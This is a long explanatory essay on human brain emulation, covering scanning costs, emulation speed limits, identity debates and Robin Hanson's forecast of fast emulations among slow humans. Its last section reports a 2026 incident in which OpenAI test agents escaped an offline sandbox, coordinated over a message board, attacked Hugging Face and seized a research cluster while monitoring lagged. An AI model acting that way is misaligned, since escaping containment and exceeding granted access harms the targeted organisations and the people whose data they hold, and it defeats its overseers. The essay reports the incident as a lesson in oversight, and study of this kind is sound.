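*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion, examines a narrower plan from the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who would use uploading to speed up AI safety researchers. Others hope to build an AI system that does this research, but an emulated researcher might be easier to trust because she would start with a human's values. Dalrymple thought that, with unlimited funding, the plan might produce human uploads before 2040.

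*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the causes of a system's behavior, from a simulation, which only matches the behavior. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent an answer, while an emulation would either remember or say that it didn't. The AI stand-ins that answer surveys in people's places are also simulations in this sense.

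To build an emulation, researchers have to scan the brain to record how its neurons connect, and they have to learn the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time.

### Scanning a brain

To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a polymer to swell the tissue to up to twenty times its size, so that a light microscope can pick out the connections. Like the older method, it destroys the brain, but it lets researchers stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't distinguish.

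The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with figures from *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the leader of the same project.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | all, in several worms | about half | basic crawling and sensing |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain | tens of thousands | parts of feeding and grooming |
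| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million | activity in small regions |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | tiny areas, in patients | a crude whole-brain run with guessed wiring |

Mapping brains has become much cheaper. The first worm map, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates that the price must fall to about one cent per neuron for a human map to cost a billion dollars.

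Scanning speed is a similar problem. Eon claims to scan one cubic millimetre of mouse brain a month and to be speeding up. At that rate a mouse brain would take about 37 years and a human brain about 100,000, so a human scan would need many thousands of microscopes working at once. Nothing in physics rules that out, and dead tissue doesn't have to be scanned quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore consider mapping a mammal's brain difficult but possible, but expect recording every neuron in a living brain to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future.

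### Learning how neurons work and change

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not what they do with the signals they receive. Scientists have had the worm's diagram for forty years and still can't reproduce the whole animal's behaviour. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that the diagram alone doesn't hold enough information.

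An experiment on worms supports him. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections. Such recordings could supply the information the diagram lacks, but according to The Transmitter's *Whole-brain bottom-up neuroscience* (2026), the existing datasets are too small for a whole-worm model and come from different worms.

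Work on the fruit fly is more encouraging. Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report, and his colleagues built a model of over 127,000 fly neurons from the wiring diagram. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the connections, and 91% of the model's 164 testable predictions about the fly proved right. But they had chosen two well-understood behaviours, feeding and grooming. The model's neurons don't fire until something stimulates them, and it leaves out most of the chemicals that alter a fly's state. Eon presents the same work as bringing a fly's brain back digitally, which overstates it, since the model can't learn or fly.

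The slow changes in a brain are harder to model than the fast ones. Neurons exchange signals within milliseconds, and scientists have had equations for that for decades. Learning changes the connections between neurons over minutes, hours and days, through chemistry that scientists understand much less well. They also can't watch a single connection change for days inside an intact brain, because the methods with enough resolution work only on dead tissue.

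Most models therefore keep the connections fixed. A human emulation built that way might think sensibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form lasting memories, so it would soon lose track of the fast events it was meant to follow. If its builders added learning rules that were slightly wrong, it might be like the person under the long-term influence of a drug, recognisable but with different moods and habits.

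The scan also has to record whatever the rules depend on. In the discussion of Dalrymple's plan, one participant reasons that thought is too fast for chemicals to diffuse far, so it must depend on electrical activity across the neurons' outer membranes and on the tiny gaps between neurons. If so, the scan can ignore much of the cell's interior but must identify the proteins in the membranes as well as their shape. The participant gives a 70% chance that these proteins will be a serious obstacle, and a 30% chance that glia will be, since these non-neuronal brain cells may also take part in computing. Others in the discussion doubt that the speed of thought is enough to decide what the scan can leave out, because glia affect how connections change.

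*We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014) proposes a simple test of whether an upload has kept what matters. Researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a signal one way and a second group to respond another way, then scan both groups and check whether each simulated worm responds as its original did. Nobody has yet built a worm model that could pass, because current models don't reproduce what an individual worm has learned.

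### How soon a human emulation could exist

Freeman and Schons worked on the same 2025 report but expect very different dates for a human brain emulation. Schons thinks a good emulation of a fly or a young fish could take three to eight years. He thinks a mouse emulation could follow some time in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the human date could easily slip by another 20 to 50 years. Freeman's timetable puts a human emulation at early 2036, when, by Schons's estimates, there might not yet be a mouse emulation.

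The two dates depend largely on how much AI can speed up the work. AI already does much of the tracing of neurons, and better systems could design experiments and fit models to data. Participants in the discussion of Dalrymple's plan expect that building and repairing the microscopes will be much harder to automate, and that noticing a missing important ingredient will be harder still. Schons similarly doubts that gains in software will multiply across dozens of steps that rely on chemistry and skilled manual work.

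To develop uploading, even a very capable AI would have to wait for tissue to absorb chemicals and for animal tests to show whether emulations behave normally. An informal estimate from 2026 is that this would take at least about six months after superintelligent AI arrives, and more realistically over a year. If minds that think 1,000 times faster than people come first, the world would already have changed without people by the time they could upload.

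Schons expects the builders of the first emulations to combine data from many brains, which would produce a working human brain without any one person's memories. That might be useful to scientists, but it wouldn't help someone who hoped to keep pace by being uploaded.

### Why one estimate stops at five times human speed

The same informal estimate includes a calculation of how fast an emulation could run. Its author wrote the main text with help from Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model. The model also wrote most of the appendices, which contain much of the arithmetic. The steps are simple enough to check, but the starting figures are uncertain.

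A computer simulates a brain in small time steps, and this estimate uses steps of 0.1 milliseconds (100 microseconds). At human speed, the computer has 100 microseconds to calculate each step. At five times human speed it has 20 microseconds, and at ten times it has 10.

The number of chips depends on memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion connections, and the computer must store the state of each one, even though most are idle at any moment. The estimate assumes that the computer can drop the weakest connections and fit the rest into about two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs roughly 20,000 chips. The estimate ranges from 10,000 to 40,000 because nobody has tested how many connections a detailed brain model can do without. Freeman's figure of 50,000 is slightly above that range.

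If 86 billion neurons are spread over 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million. The estimate uses a fairly detailed model that divides each neuron into five parts and needs about 345 calculations per neuron per jump. An H100 can do about 130 trillion such calculations a second, so each jump takes about 11 microseconds:

4.3 million neurons × 345 calculations ÷ 130 trillion per second ≈ 11 microseconds

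At five times human speed, the 11-microsecond calculation leaves nine microseconds for the chips to send each other signals and update the connections. At ten times, the computer would have only 10 microseconds, less than the calculation takes. The estimated maximum is therefore about five times human speed.

At $2 an hour for each chip, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour to run. It would do five hours of thinking in that time, so each hour of thought would cost $8,000, compared with perhaps $200 for a senior professional. The same money could hire many experts to share the work, but they couldn't give one person more time to think before a deadline.

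Running at five times human speed would help noticeably in some of the earlier cases. An emulated team leader could read about 1,200 words a minute, half as fast as Claude Opus 5 ordinarily writes. The user who needs twelve minutes to read an agent's report and object would need only 2.4 minutes if she were emulated. She could then catch a mistake that takes a week at human speed when the agent runs up to 4,200 times faster than a biological human, instead of 840 times. But a digital mind running at 1,000 times human speed would still be 200 times faster than her emulation.

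No existing system comes close to running a copy of a human brain at higher speed. Schons describes a 2024 experiment at Fudan University in China, the nearest thing so far to a whole human brain model. It simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips, with wiring inferred from brain scans of one of the researchers. It ran at 1/120 of human speed, taking ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity, and the chips spent much of that time waiting for each other's messages. An emulation at five times human speed would have to run 600 times faster and use more detailed neurons.

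### Hardware and models that might run faster

The limit of five times human speed applies to one kind of chip and one kind of model, at one price. With 40,000 chips instead of 20,000, each chip would have half as many neurons and could finish its calculation in less than six microseconds. That would allow about 17 times human speed if the chips could exchange signals quickly enough. The emulation would cost twice as much per hour but might do more than twice as much thinking.

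Exchanging signals may also be easier than estimated. The estimate assumes that every chip waits for the others after each time step of 0.1 milliseconds. But a signal usually takes around a millisecond to travel from one neuron to another, so chips could plausibly send messages in batches, perhaps once every ten steps.

A simpler model would raise the limit further. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a neuron takes between 0.3 million and 4 million calculations per second, depending on the model's detail. At the lower figure, each of the 20,000 chips would need only about one microsecond per jump, allowing roughly 100 times human speed. At that point, sending a message between chips takes about as long as the calculation, so speeding up the calculation further would not help much.

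Beyond that, the computer itself would have to be different, perhaps with memory chips and processors closer together so that data travelled a shorter distance. BrainScaleS, a research project at Heidelberg University, builds electronic circuits that behave like neurons instead of calculating what neurons would do. These circuits run about 1,000 times faster than living neurons, although each chip has only a few hundred of them. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second, while light in a glass fibre covers that distance in less than a millionth of a second. Someone with enough money might one day build an emulation that runs at 1,000 times human speed, as the economist Robin Hanson assumes in his forecast, but nobody has shown how to do this for a whole brain.

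In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith suggested that about a thousand trillion calculations a second would probably be enough to match the brain at its tasks, hundreds of times fewer than the detailed emulation needs. But a system can match someone's abilities without being that person. One way to reach such a low figure would be to train a neural network to imitate the emulation. The network might copy the next few seconds of someone's behaviour well, but it's much less clear that it would change its mind over the years as that person would. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definition it would be a simulation, so the least computationally demanding way of gaining speed could turn the upload back into a stand-in.

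### Who gains the speed

Suppose a woman's brain could be scanned without harming it, and a computer then ran an emulation of it at five times human speed. The woman herself would think no faster than before. The emulation would remember her childhood and share her opinions, so it would make an unusually well-informed delegate, but she would still need to tell it what she wants and find out what it does. After a year apart, it would have had five years of experiences that she hadn't.

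Scanning as researchers now conceive it would kill her instead, which removes the slow original but doesn't obviously make her any faster. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined almost the same case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his story, a machine records every cell of a traveller's body and destroys the body, and another machine builds an exact replica on Mars. Later the machine leaves the original alive but fatally damages his heart, and he can speak to his replica while he is dying.

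Parfit concluded that people care too much about whether the replica is the same person. He thought they should care instead about whether someone in the future will have the right mental connections to them, such as memories, intentions and character. If a replica has these, being destroyed and copied is about as good as ordinary survival. Someone who accepts this can regard an accurate emulation as a way to become faster.

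Others hold that a person is a living body, so destroying the body kills the person, however good the copy is. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist interviewed by the McGovern Institute, says she is her body as much as her thoughts, and doubts that she would be alive in any meaningful sense as thoughts on a computer. Her colleague Catherine Liang warns of catastrophic risks if uploading only makes a copy while the original dies. The emulation might also have no experiences at all. Alan Jasanoff, another researcher there, points out that even a complete map of the brain's interactions wouldn't easily explain why people feel things as they do.

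Supporters of uploading often imagine doctors replacing a person's neurons one at a time with electronic ones that work identically. She would presumably go on talking and remembering, and it is hard to say which replacement would kill her. This argument supports gradual replacement more than uploading by slicing up the brain all at once. But if identity doesn't depend on the material, it's hard to see why the pace of replacement should matter so much.

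A milder alternative would avoid the dilemma. Researchers led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick propose combining microscopic maps of small regions, statistics about typical wiring and MRI scans of the individual, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* (2026). Their "digital twin" would stay connected to a living person and change as she changes. It would lack most of her own connections, so it would fill the gaps with wiring typical of other people. Jeffrey Brown, also at the McGovern Institute, worries that people could give up their health or their agency to a digital model that isn't really them.

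### Deciding to become digital

In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines how someone might make this choice. In the first sketch, a friend called Alice asks to catch up by video because she no longer has a physical body. She nearly cancelled the procedure, but she went under anaesthetic at the clinic and woke on a mountainside without her chronic back pain. When the reader protests that she must be dead, Alice lists what frightens her about death: the world would have nobody like her, her plans would stop halfway, and the people who love her would lose her. None of this has happened, so she sees no reason to say she died.

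At first only adventurous people and the terminally ill follow Alice. Then companies start making job offers that require the applicant to go digital and work as fast as the digital staff. Young adults upload and their parents join them. Eventually nearly everyone the reader knows is digital, and so are the best jobs. The reader can still refuse, but refusing now means giving up far more than it did when Alice uploaded.

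The second sketch is about a digital person with a deadline, who orders a temporary copy of herself to write half a report. She wakes in a hotel room and finds that she is the copy. She had wanted a copy to help her, she says, and hadn't wanted to be one. The original offers her three options:

- write her half, have dinner with her favourite people and go to sleep for good, while the original goes on living;
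- write her half and retire to a community of other copies who run very slowly, and so cheaply;
- refuse to stop and live on at full speed as something like a twin, in which case neither of them may make a temporary copy again.

The second option recreates the original problem. Life in the retirement community feels normal to the people in it, but the full-speed world moves much faster than they do, just as digital minds would move much faster than biological humans. A digital person can still fall behind other digital people, because speed costs money and whoever pays for the computer can reduce it.

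### The person who uploads

By the first test of agency, an uploaded person has set the aim if she chose the procedure freely, as Alice did. Someone who uploads because she would otherwise lose her profession has a weaker claim to have set it, like the plumber who needs an AI agent because her rivals have one. Unlike the uploaded person, the plumber can reverse her choice, since she can stop using her agent at the end of the month.

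Checking whether the copy still pursued her aims would be harder. When the reader asks Alice whether she is conscious, she replies that she seems to be the same as she was. A faulty copy might say so just as sincerely, because it would judge the change with the same altered brain. Her friends could compare the copy's answers with those she gave before the scan, but people change their answers anyway, as Park and colleagues' participants did after two weeks. A slight shift in her values could be hard to tell from ordinary inconsistency, and it could grow large over years of fast thinking.

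She can't reverse the decision to upload, because the clinic has destroyed her brain. Wiener's warning about purposes that nobody can correct afterwards fully applies to her. Once she is digital, she has a protection that biological humans lack, because she could save a copy of herself each month and return to it if an upgrade went wrong. She would lose the time since the last copy, and someone would have to notice the problem.

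She would also depend on whoever ran the computer. At $40,000 an hour, a year of continuous thought would cost about $350 million. If her employer stopped paying, she might slow down or stop. The operator could copy or alter her without asking. To pass the third test, she would need enforceable rights over the machine, such as a guaranteed minimum speed and a ban on changing her without her consent.

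### The people who stay biological

Few people would gain speed this way at first. According to the informal estimate, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2027 could run only about 5,000 human emulations, and 1% of the chips, a more realistic share, could run 50. Running emulations would also mean taking chips from AI systems that do most work far more cheaply. The first fast humans would probably be very rich, or employees of a government or company that wanted them for a particular job.

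Everyone else would then share the world with fast minds that didn't act on their behalf. These minds would at least have begun as people, and might care about the families they had left at ordinary speed. At five times human speed, the two groups could still work together. If a biological colleague took three days to answer a message, the wait would feel like fifteen days to the emulation, which is slow but not unusual in office life. At 1,000 times human speed, they could hardly work together.

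Some emulations could act on behalf of people who stayed biological. For example, a country might upload one trusted official to supervise its AI systems at five times human speed. Voters could set her aim by law, but she would make five weeks' worth of decisions every week, and they might need summaries to keep track. They would also find it harder to change course. If elections were held every four years, she would live through twenty years between them and might come to want things that nobody had voted for. Voters would need an election about every ten months for her to face them as often, in her own time, as an ordinary official does.

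## Robin Hanson's forecast of slow humans among fast emulations

An emulated official who thinks five times faster than her voters could still meet them now and then, but at 1,000 times human speed, a one-hour meeting would take up six weeks of her subjective time. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, tries to work out what a society with minds that fast would be like. He supposes that emulations, which he calls "ems", become cheap within perhaps a century, and uses standard economics, physics and sociology to work out what follows. He says he is describing a likely world, not advocating it.

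### An economy that doubles every month

In Hanson's scenario, employers freely copy the thousand or so people best suited to the available jobs. The copies compete with each other, and their wages fall to within about a factor of four of what it costs to run them. Most work in virtual offices in a few hot, dense cities, typically at about 1,000 times human speed. They do almost every job better than biological humans, who can no longer earn wages. Humans live far from the cities on returns from their shares, land and patents. In Klein's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says the change could happen within five years. The era might last only a year or two of ordinary time, which would feel like a thousand years or more to a typical emulation.

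The economy could grow very fast because factories would make new workers, in the form of computers, as quickly as they make other machines. Hanson estimates the speed in two ways. The first uses a 3D printer that can make about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. The second uses past growth. According to the introduction to *The Age of Em*, the human population doubled roughly every 250,000 years among foragers and every 1,000 years among farmers, and industrial output has doubled every 15 years. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to weeks or months. Hanson settles on one month.

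Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, disputed this estimate on Econlib in June 2016. He argued that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to natural resources, would prevent such growth. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that similar obstacles had not stopped farming or industry from speeding up growth. Those precedents show that growth rates can jump, but they give little support for a particular rate, and Hanson himself calls the historical pattern a weak clue. If Caplan is right, emulations could still think 1,000 times faster than people, but humans' investments would grow much more slowly than Hanson estimates.

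Hanson also assumes that brains can be scanned and copied cheaply, that markets stay competitive with little regulation, and that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond small adjustments. Bayesian Investor's review *The Age of Em* (2016) rates the idea that human-level intelligence is hard to understand among the most doubtful of Hanson's assumptions. Hanson further assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. This last assumption looks much less likely now that copies of Claude can translate half a million lines of code in under two weeks, while a human emulation is decades away even on Schons's optimistic dates. If AI systems come first, Hanson's arithmetic about speed would still mostly apply to them, but not his arguments that rely on fast minds having human feelings and friends.

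### Why emulations run at 1,000 times human speed

A brain uses billions of slow neurons acting at once. Hanson reasons that a computer could therefore run an emulation twice as fast by using about twice as much hardware, so cost rises in proportion to speed. In *Scales*, a chapter of his book, he estimates how far this proportion holds. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest electronic circuits switch about 10 billion times faster. If a computer needed 10,000 of these switching cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, the emulation could run a million times faster than a brain. This figure is a guess about future hardware and is far above the speeds that today's chips seem to allow.

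If cost is proportional to speed, an hour of thought costs the same at any speed. An employer can buy 1,000 hours of an emulation's work spread over six weeks or done in one hour, for the same price. The choice of speed therefore depends on other factors, and Hanson sees drawbacks to running too slowly or too fast. If an emulation runs too slowly, its job changes during its career because the economy doubles before the career is over. At 1,000 times human speed, a century-long career takes only 37 days. If an emulation runs too fast, it can't hold a conversation across its own city because signals take time to travel. At 1,000 times human speed, two emulations have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticeable delays. At 10,000 times, the distance shrinks to 1.5 kilometres. In a later chapter, *Variations*, Hanson puts the common speed within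 a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed, or between 250 and 4,000 times.

### How slow an emulation can usefully go

An emulation that needs to save money can slow down, but only to a point. Even a paused emulation needs somewhere to store the contents of its brain, and storage costs the same whatever the speed. The total cost can be written as:

cost per hour = storage × (1 + speed ÷ base speed)

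An emulation's base speed is the speed at which its storage and computing cost the same. Well above that speed, halving the speed nearly halves the total cost. At the base speed, halving the speed saves only a quarter of the total cost, and stopping altogether saves only half.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, worked out the figure for Hanson's book. Her *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (2015) gives a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. An emulation that had run at the middle speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. The estimate uses present-day prices, and Hanson notes in *The Ghosts Of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the ratio between the two costs has apparently changed little in four decades.

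Whether slowing an emulation saves money smoothly depends on how the computer is built. In the hardware estimate that tops out at five times human speed, just holding one brain's connections takes about 20,000 chips, so slowing that emulation to human speed would free almost no chips. To save money, many slow emulations would have to take turns on the same chips while the rest waited in cheaper storage, and each swap would require moving millions of gigabytes.

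If an emulation's running cost is proportional to its speed, slowing down is a cheap way to retire. Each hour of thought costs the same at any speed, but a slower emulation's savings have more time to grow between those hours. In an economy that doubles every month, an emulation living at 1,000 times human speed has to pay for 83 years of its own life between one doubling and the next. At human speed, it has to pay for only a month, so it could live off investments a thousandth as large.

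The same choice comes up constantly in Hanson's scenario, because most emulations at any moment are what he calls spurs. A spur is a temporary copy that does a task for a few hours, then either ends or retires to a much slower speed, like the copy in Karnofsky's sketch who wakes up in a hotel room. Hanson expects emulations to see ending a spur as a choice about what to remember, not as a death.

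Savings can't protect retired emulations if their civilisation collapses. If it collapses after two years, a retiree running at human speed gets two more years of life, but one running at a millionth of human speed gets about a minute. Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts because they respond slowly, have little wealth or influence, and can usually be ignored. Biological humans think at the speed of a retiree who has slowed down a thousandfold.

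### An hour with a manager who thinks 1,000 times faster

Suppose a woman owns shares in a company run by an emulation, and she asks its manager for an hour of his time.

He could stay at full speed. An hour for her would be 1,000 hours for him, and if she speaks 150 words a minute, he would hear a new word about every seven minutes. He would presumably do other work between words. A two-second pause would give him 33 minutes to prepare his answer. This would suit her if she wanted information, but if she wanted to challenge his pay, he could consult a lawyer between her sentences. Hanson expects this advantage to push important negotiators towards higher speeds.

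He could also slow down to human speed for the hour. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that emulations of very different speeds could talk naturally if the slower one moved to faster hardware for a while. A biological human can't speed up this way, so the emulation would have to slow down. The manager would then give her an ordinary conversation, with no more time to think than she had. Meanwhile, his colleagues would live through six weeks, or about 500 hours of work at the 12-hour working day that Hanson thinks likely. A commenter on Overcoming Bias compared such visits to a safari in another star system, from which the traveller comes home to find friends and family completely changed.

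Or the manager could send a copy of himself that runs at human speed. Running the copy for an hour would take as much computing as the manager uses in 3.6 seconds. The copy would have his memories and opinions, and if it stopped for a minute to ask him something, he would have 17 hours of subjective time to think it over. He could supervise the copy easily because he is faster than it is, whereas the shareholder is slower than those who act for him.

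She would get a real conversation, but with the manager as he was when the meeting began. By the end, the original would have lived through another six weeks. Hanson treats merging the memories of two copies only as a variation on his main scenario, so the copy would probably write a report and then end or retire. If she came back a week later, the manager would have lived through 19 years and might remember only that he had once read a report about her visit. The company could keep the same copy on to look after her, but that copy would speak for a man 19 years older than the one it remembered being.

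A human who asks to see an important emulation would usually get a copy, because sending one is the cheapest option for the company. A copy is enough if she only wants advice, but to change the company's course, she would also need the manager to act on what the copy wrote.

### The work that stays near human speed

Humans could have longer relationships with emulations that always run at about human speed. Hanson expects that speed mainly among emulations who often talk to humans, presumably including receptionists, carers and sales staff.

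Other emulations run slowly because they handle physical objects. A human arm takes a fraction of a second to swing, so a brain that reacts much faster than its body can move has little use for the extra speed. An emulation with a human-sized robot body would therefore think at about human speed, while one running 1,000 times faster would suit a body two millimetres tall. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson guesses that perhaps 20% of emulations do physical work, though many of them might have much smaller bodies.

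In Hanson's forecast, managers and software engineers run faster than other workers, because one very fast mind can coordinate work that would otherwise take a committee. The emulations that people met every day would therefore be among the slowest, and Hanson expects slow emulations to have low status. They could pass on a human's complaint but probably couldn't do much about it. In politics, Hanson thinks "one em, one vote" would work badly and that votes weighted by speed might be feasible. If the same weighting covered biological humans, each would have a thousandth of a typical emulation's vote.

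### Shares as the thinnest kind of delegation

In Hanson's scenario, humans keep their place in the economy mostly as owners. They originally owned everything the new economy grew from, and he expects their share of its wealth to fall while the total rises quickly. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year. If humans' share fell from 100% to 10% over that year, they would still be about 400 times richer, and the emulations would own the other 90%.

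Caplan denies that this makes humans marginal. Hanson replied that he had borrowed the word from people who complained, after his talks, that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action. He accepted that humans could for a while own most of the new economy and decide how to spend its spare resources. Caplan called such complaints silly, since nobody pities the majority shareholders of General Motors for not assembling cars. But ownership may give less control than that comparison suggests. When an Econlib reader assumed that humans would control the emulations from the start, Hanson answered that control isn't always easy, citing the limited control stockholders have over public companies today.

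Owning shares is a form of delegation with very little instruction or oversight. Someone buying a bicycle through an agent tells the agent what kind he wants, while a shareholder mostly leaves managers with a general duty to make money. She can read about their work in quarterly reports, but at 1,000 times human speed, 250 years pass between reports, long enough for two managers to serve century-long careers one after the other. She can vote at the annual meeting, which comes once every thousand years of the company's time. She can sell her shares in a moment, but whoever bought them would know far more about the company than she did.

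A slow human's claim to her property has to survive without her attention. Hanson's chapter on humans explains why he thinks it might. People today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on, and partly because they have friends and relatives among the retired. Emulations might leave humans and their property alone for the same reasons. They don't expect to become human, but they do expect to grow old and slow down, so a court that let someone rob a slow human would worry every emulation with a pension. Hanson therefore recommends mixing human and emulation institutions as much as possible, so that nobody could attack one group's property without endangering the other's.

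This protects her better against open theft than against a company that acts within its rules while she is asleep. Suppose that once a year, in the managers' time, her company issues 5% more shares at half their value and gives existing owners 30 days to buy their portion. Those 30 days would last 43 minutes of her time, and she would get 83 such offers in a month of her time. If she missed them all, her shares would be worth less than a seventh of what they would otherwise have been, even though the company had offered every owner the same terms.

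Lawmakers could require companies to wait 30 days of human time, but that would be 82 years for the managers. They could instead forbid companies to sell shares below their value and have fast courts enforce the ban. Or the shareholder could hire a fast trustee to accept or refuse offers for her. She would then also depend on the trustee's loyalty, which she could check no more often than she checks the company.

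### Whether emulations would take the humans' income

*Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World*, a guest essay on Scientific American's former blog network, calls Hanson's picture too optimistic. It argues that very clever uploads should be able to work out how to take all the income from biological humans, who would then die out unless the uploads chose to support them. The essay doesn't explain how the uploads would do this, or why they would risk damaging the institutions that protect their own savings. But a method like the cheap share offers would avoid most of that risk, because it hurts only owners who are too slow to reply. Emulations in fast retirement could still object, as could any who expected to slow down later. Slow owners would be safest if influential emulations planned to become slow owners themselves.

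Caplan's objection concerns outright seizure. Even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he argued, so many generations would pass in one human year that the yearly risk would be about 40%. That figure requires about 100 generations. At 1,000 times human speed, a human year holds 40 generations of 25 years each, which gives a risk of 18%:

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18

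Counting each century-long career as a generation would reduce the risk to 5%. With 25-year generations, the risk over ten human years is 87%. The calculation treats the generations as independent. The risk could fall over time if laws grew stronger with age. Caplan thinks it would rise, because each generation would feel less connected to humans than the one before.

Hanson replied that Caplan had mistaken "a reasonable hope" for reassurance. He wrote that he could offer few guarantees and say little about what would happen after the first year or two. Caplan answered on Econlib that this didn't address his argument, and asked Hanson to say what was wrong with it. Caplan has a point, because Hanson's reasons for hope explain only why the risk in each generation of emulations might be small. Humans would live through dozens of those generations in a year, so a small risk in each isn't enough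 to keep them safe.

Caplan isn't very worried, because he doubts that emulations would behave like ordinary humans. He expects employers to copy the most docile and hard-working people, who would then stay obedient and own nothing. Hanson disagrees, saying that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots and that he found no research suggesting docile workers do best in modern jobs. If Caplan is right, humans might keep their property, but a docile emulated manager would still need instructions. A human owner could give them only once in a great many of the manager's working days, so in practice the manager would take orders from someone faster.

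### What the book leaves out about humans

In his short assessment on Econlib, Caplan also complained that a book about the future spends, by his estimate, only about 2% of its length on biological humans. He thought this showed that Hanson cared only about the emulations, even though Hanson claimed to take no position on whether they are conscious.

Hanson replied that very little happens to biological humans during the era. Caplan called this bizarre, since those humans become fabulously rich almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to status, religion and party politics.

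Hanson explains in his chapter on humans that they live through days while emulations live through years, so they have time for only modest changes in how they think and behave. Most changes to their lives come from wars, prices, rents and a flood of new products, and few come from their own decisions. Humans might take years to answer Caplan's questions about happiness and family size, and by then, on Hanson's timetable, the era of emulations would be over.

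The book's forecast of wealth also applies to humans as a group, so someone who lives on wages and owns no shares would lose their income when emulations took their job. Hanson advises holding varied assets, or insurance that would cover a person's needs in this scenario, and arranging this early, since there might be no clear warning. The insurer would have to survive the change and still honour the policy after emulations had taken over its management.

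## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack and the attempts to slow AI down

In July 2026, staff at two AI companies experienced a much milder version of what Hanson forecasts for biological humans. A group of AI agents carried out an attack over one weekend, and people took more than six weeks to explain it.

### A weekend attack and a slow discovery

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and use security flaws. It intended the agents to work alone and offline, but they found ways to message each other and reach the internet. Some then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated with Redwood Research,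 an AI safety organisation.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and got online during training | An OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded an internal system until it failed | OpenAI repaired the system and resumed testing |
| 8 July, evening | Started a new message board | |
| 11 July | Attacked Hugging Face, with about 700 agents taking part | |
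| 13 July | Turned back to OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | Were still active at OpenAI | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI got an alert on the 19th, linked its agents to the attack on the 20th and said so publicly on the 21st |
| 26 August | | OpenAI and METR published their reports |

Hugging Face shut the agents out two days after they entered its live systems, according to Dubach, who worked from the company's records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI with much of the detection and analysis. This is some evidence that fast AI delegates can protect slow people from fast attackers, though the account is the defender's own.

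OpenAI connected its agents with the attack 12 days after the first message on the new board. By then, Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The agents' speed explains only part of the delay. The first signs appeared more than six weeks before the attack, which is plenty of time for people thinking at ordinary speed. But the leaders who handled the system failure in early July didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI says its present monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar problem.

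People outside the company may wait much longer to hear. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese-language article from December 2026, repeats a Euronews report that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into American and Australian government websites. The Australian case involved a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The break-in happened in June, but the Australian government didn't receive a report of it until September. Until then, it had no reason to check whether anyone's records were affected. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

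### Reading what the agents wrote

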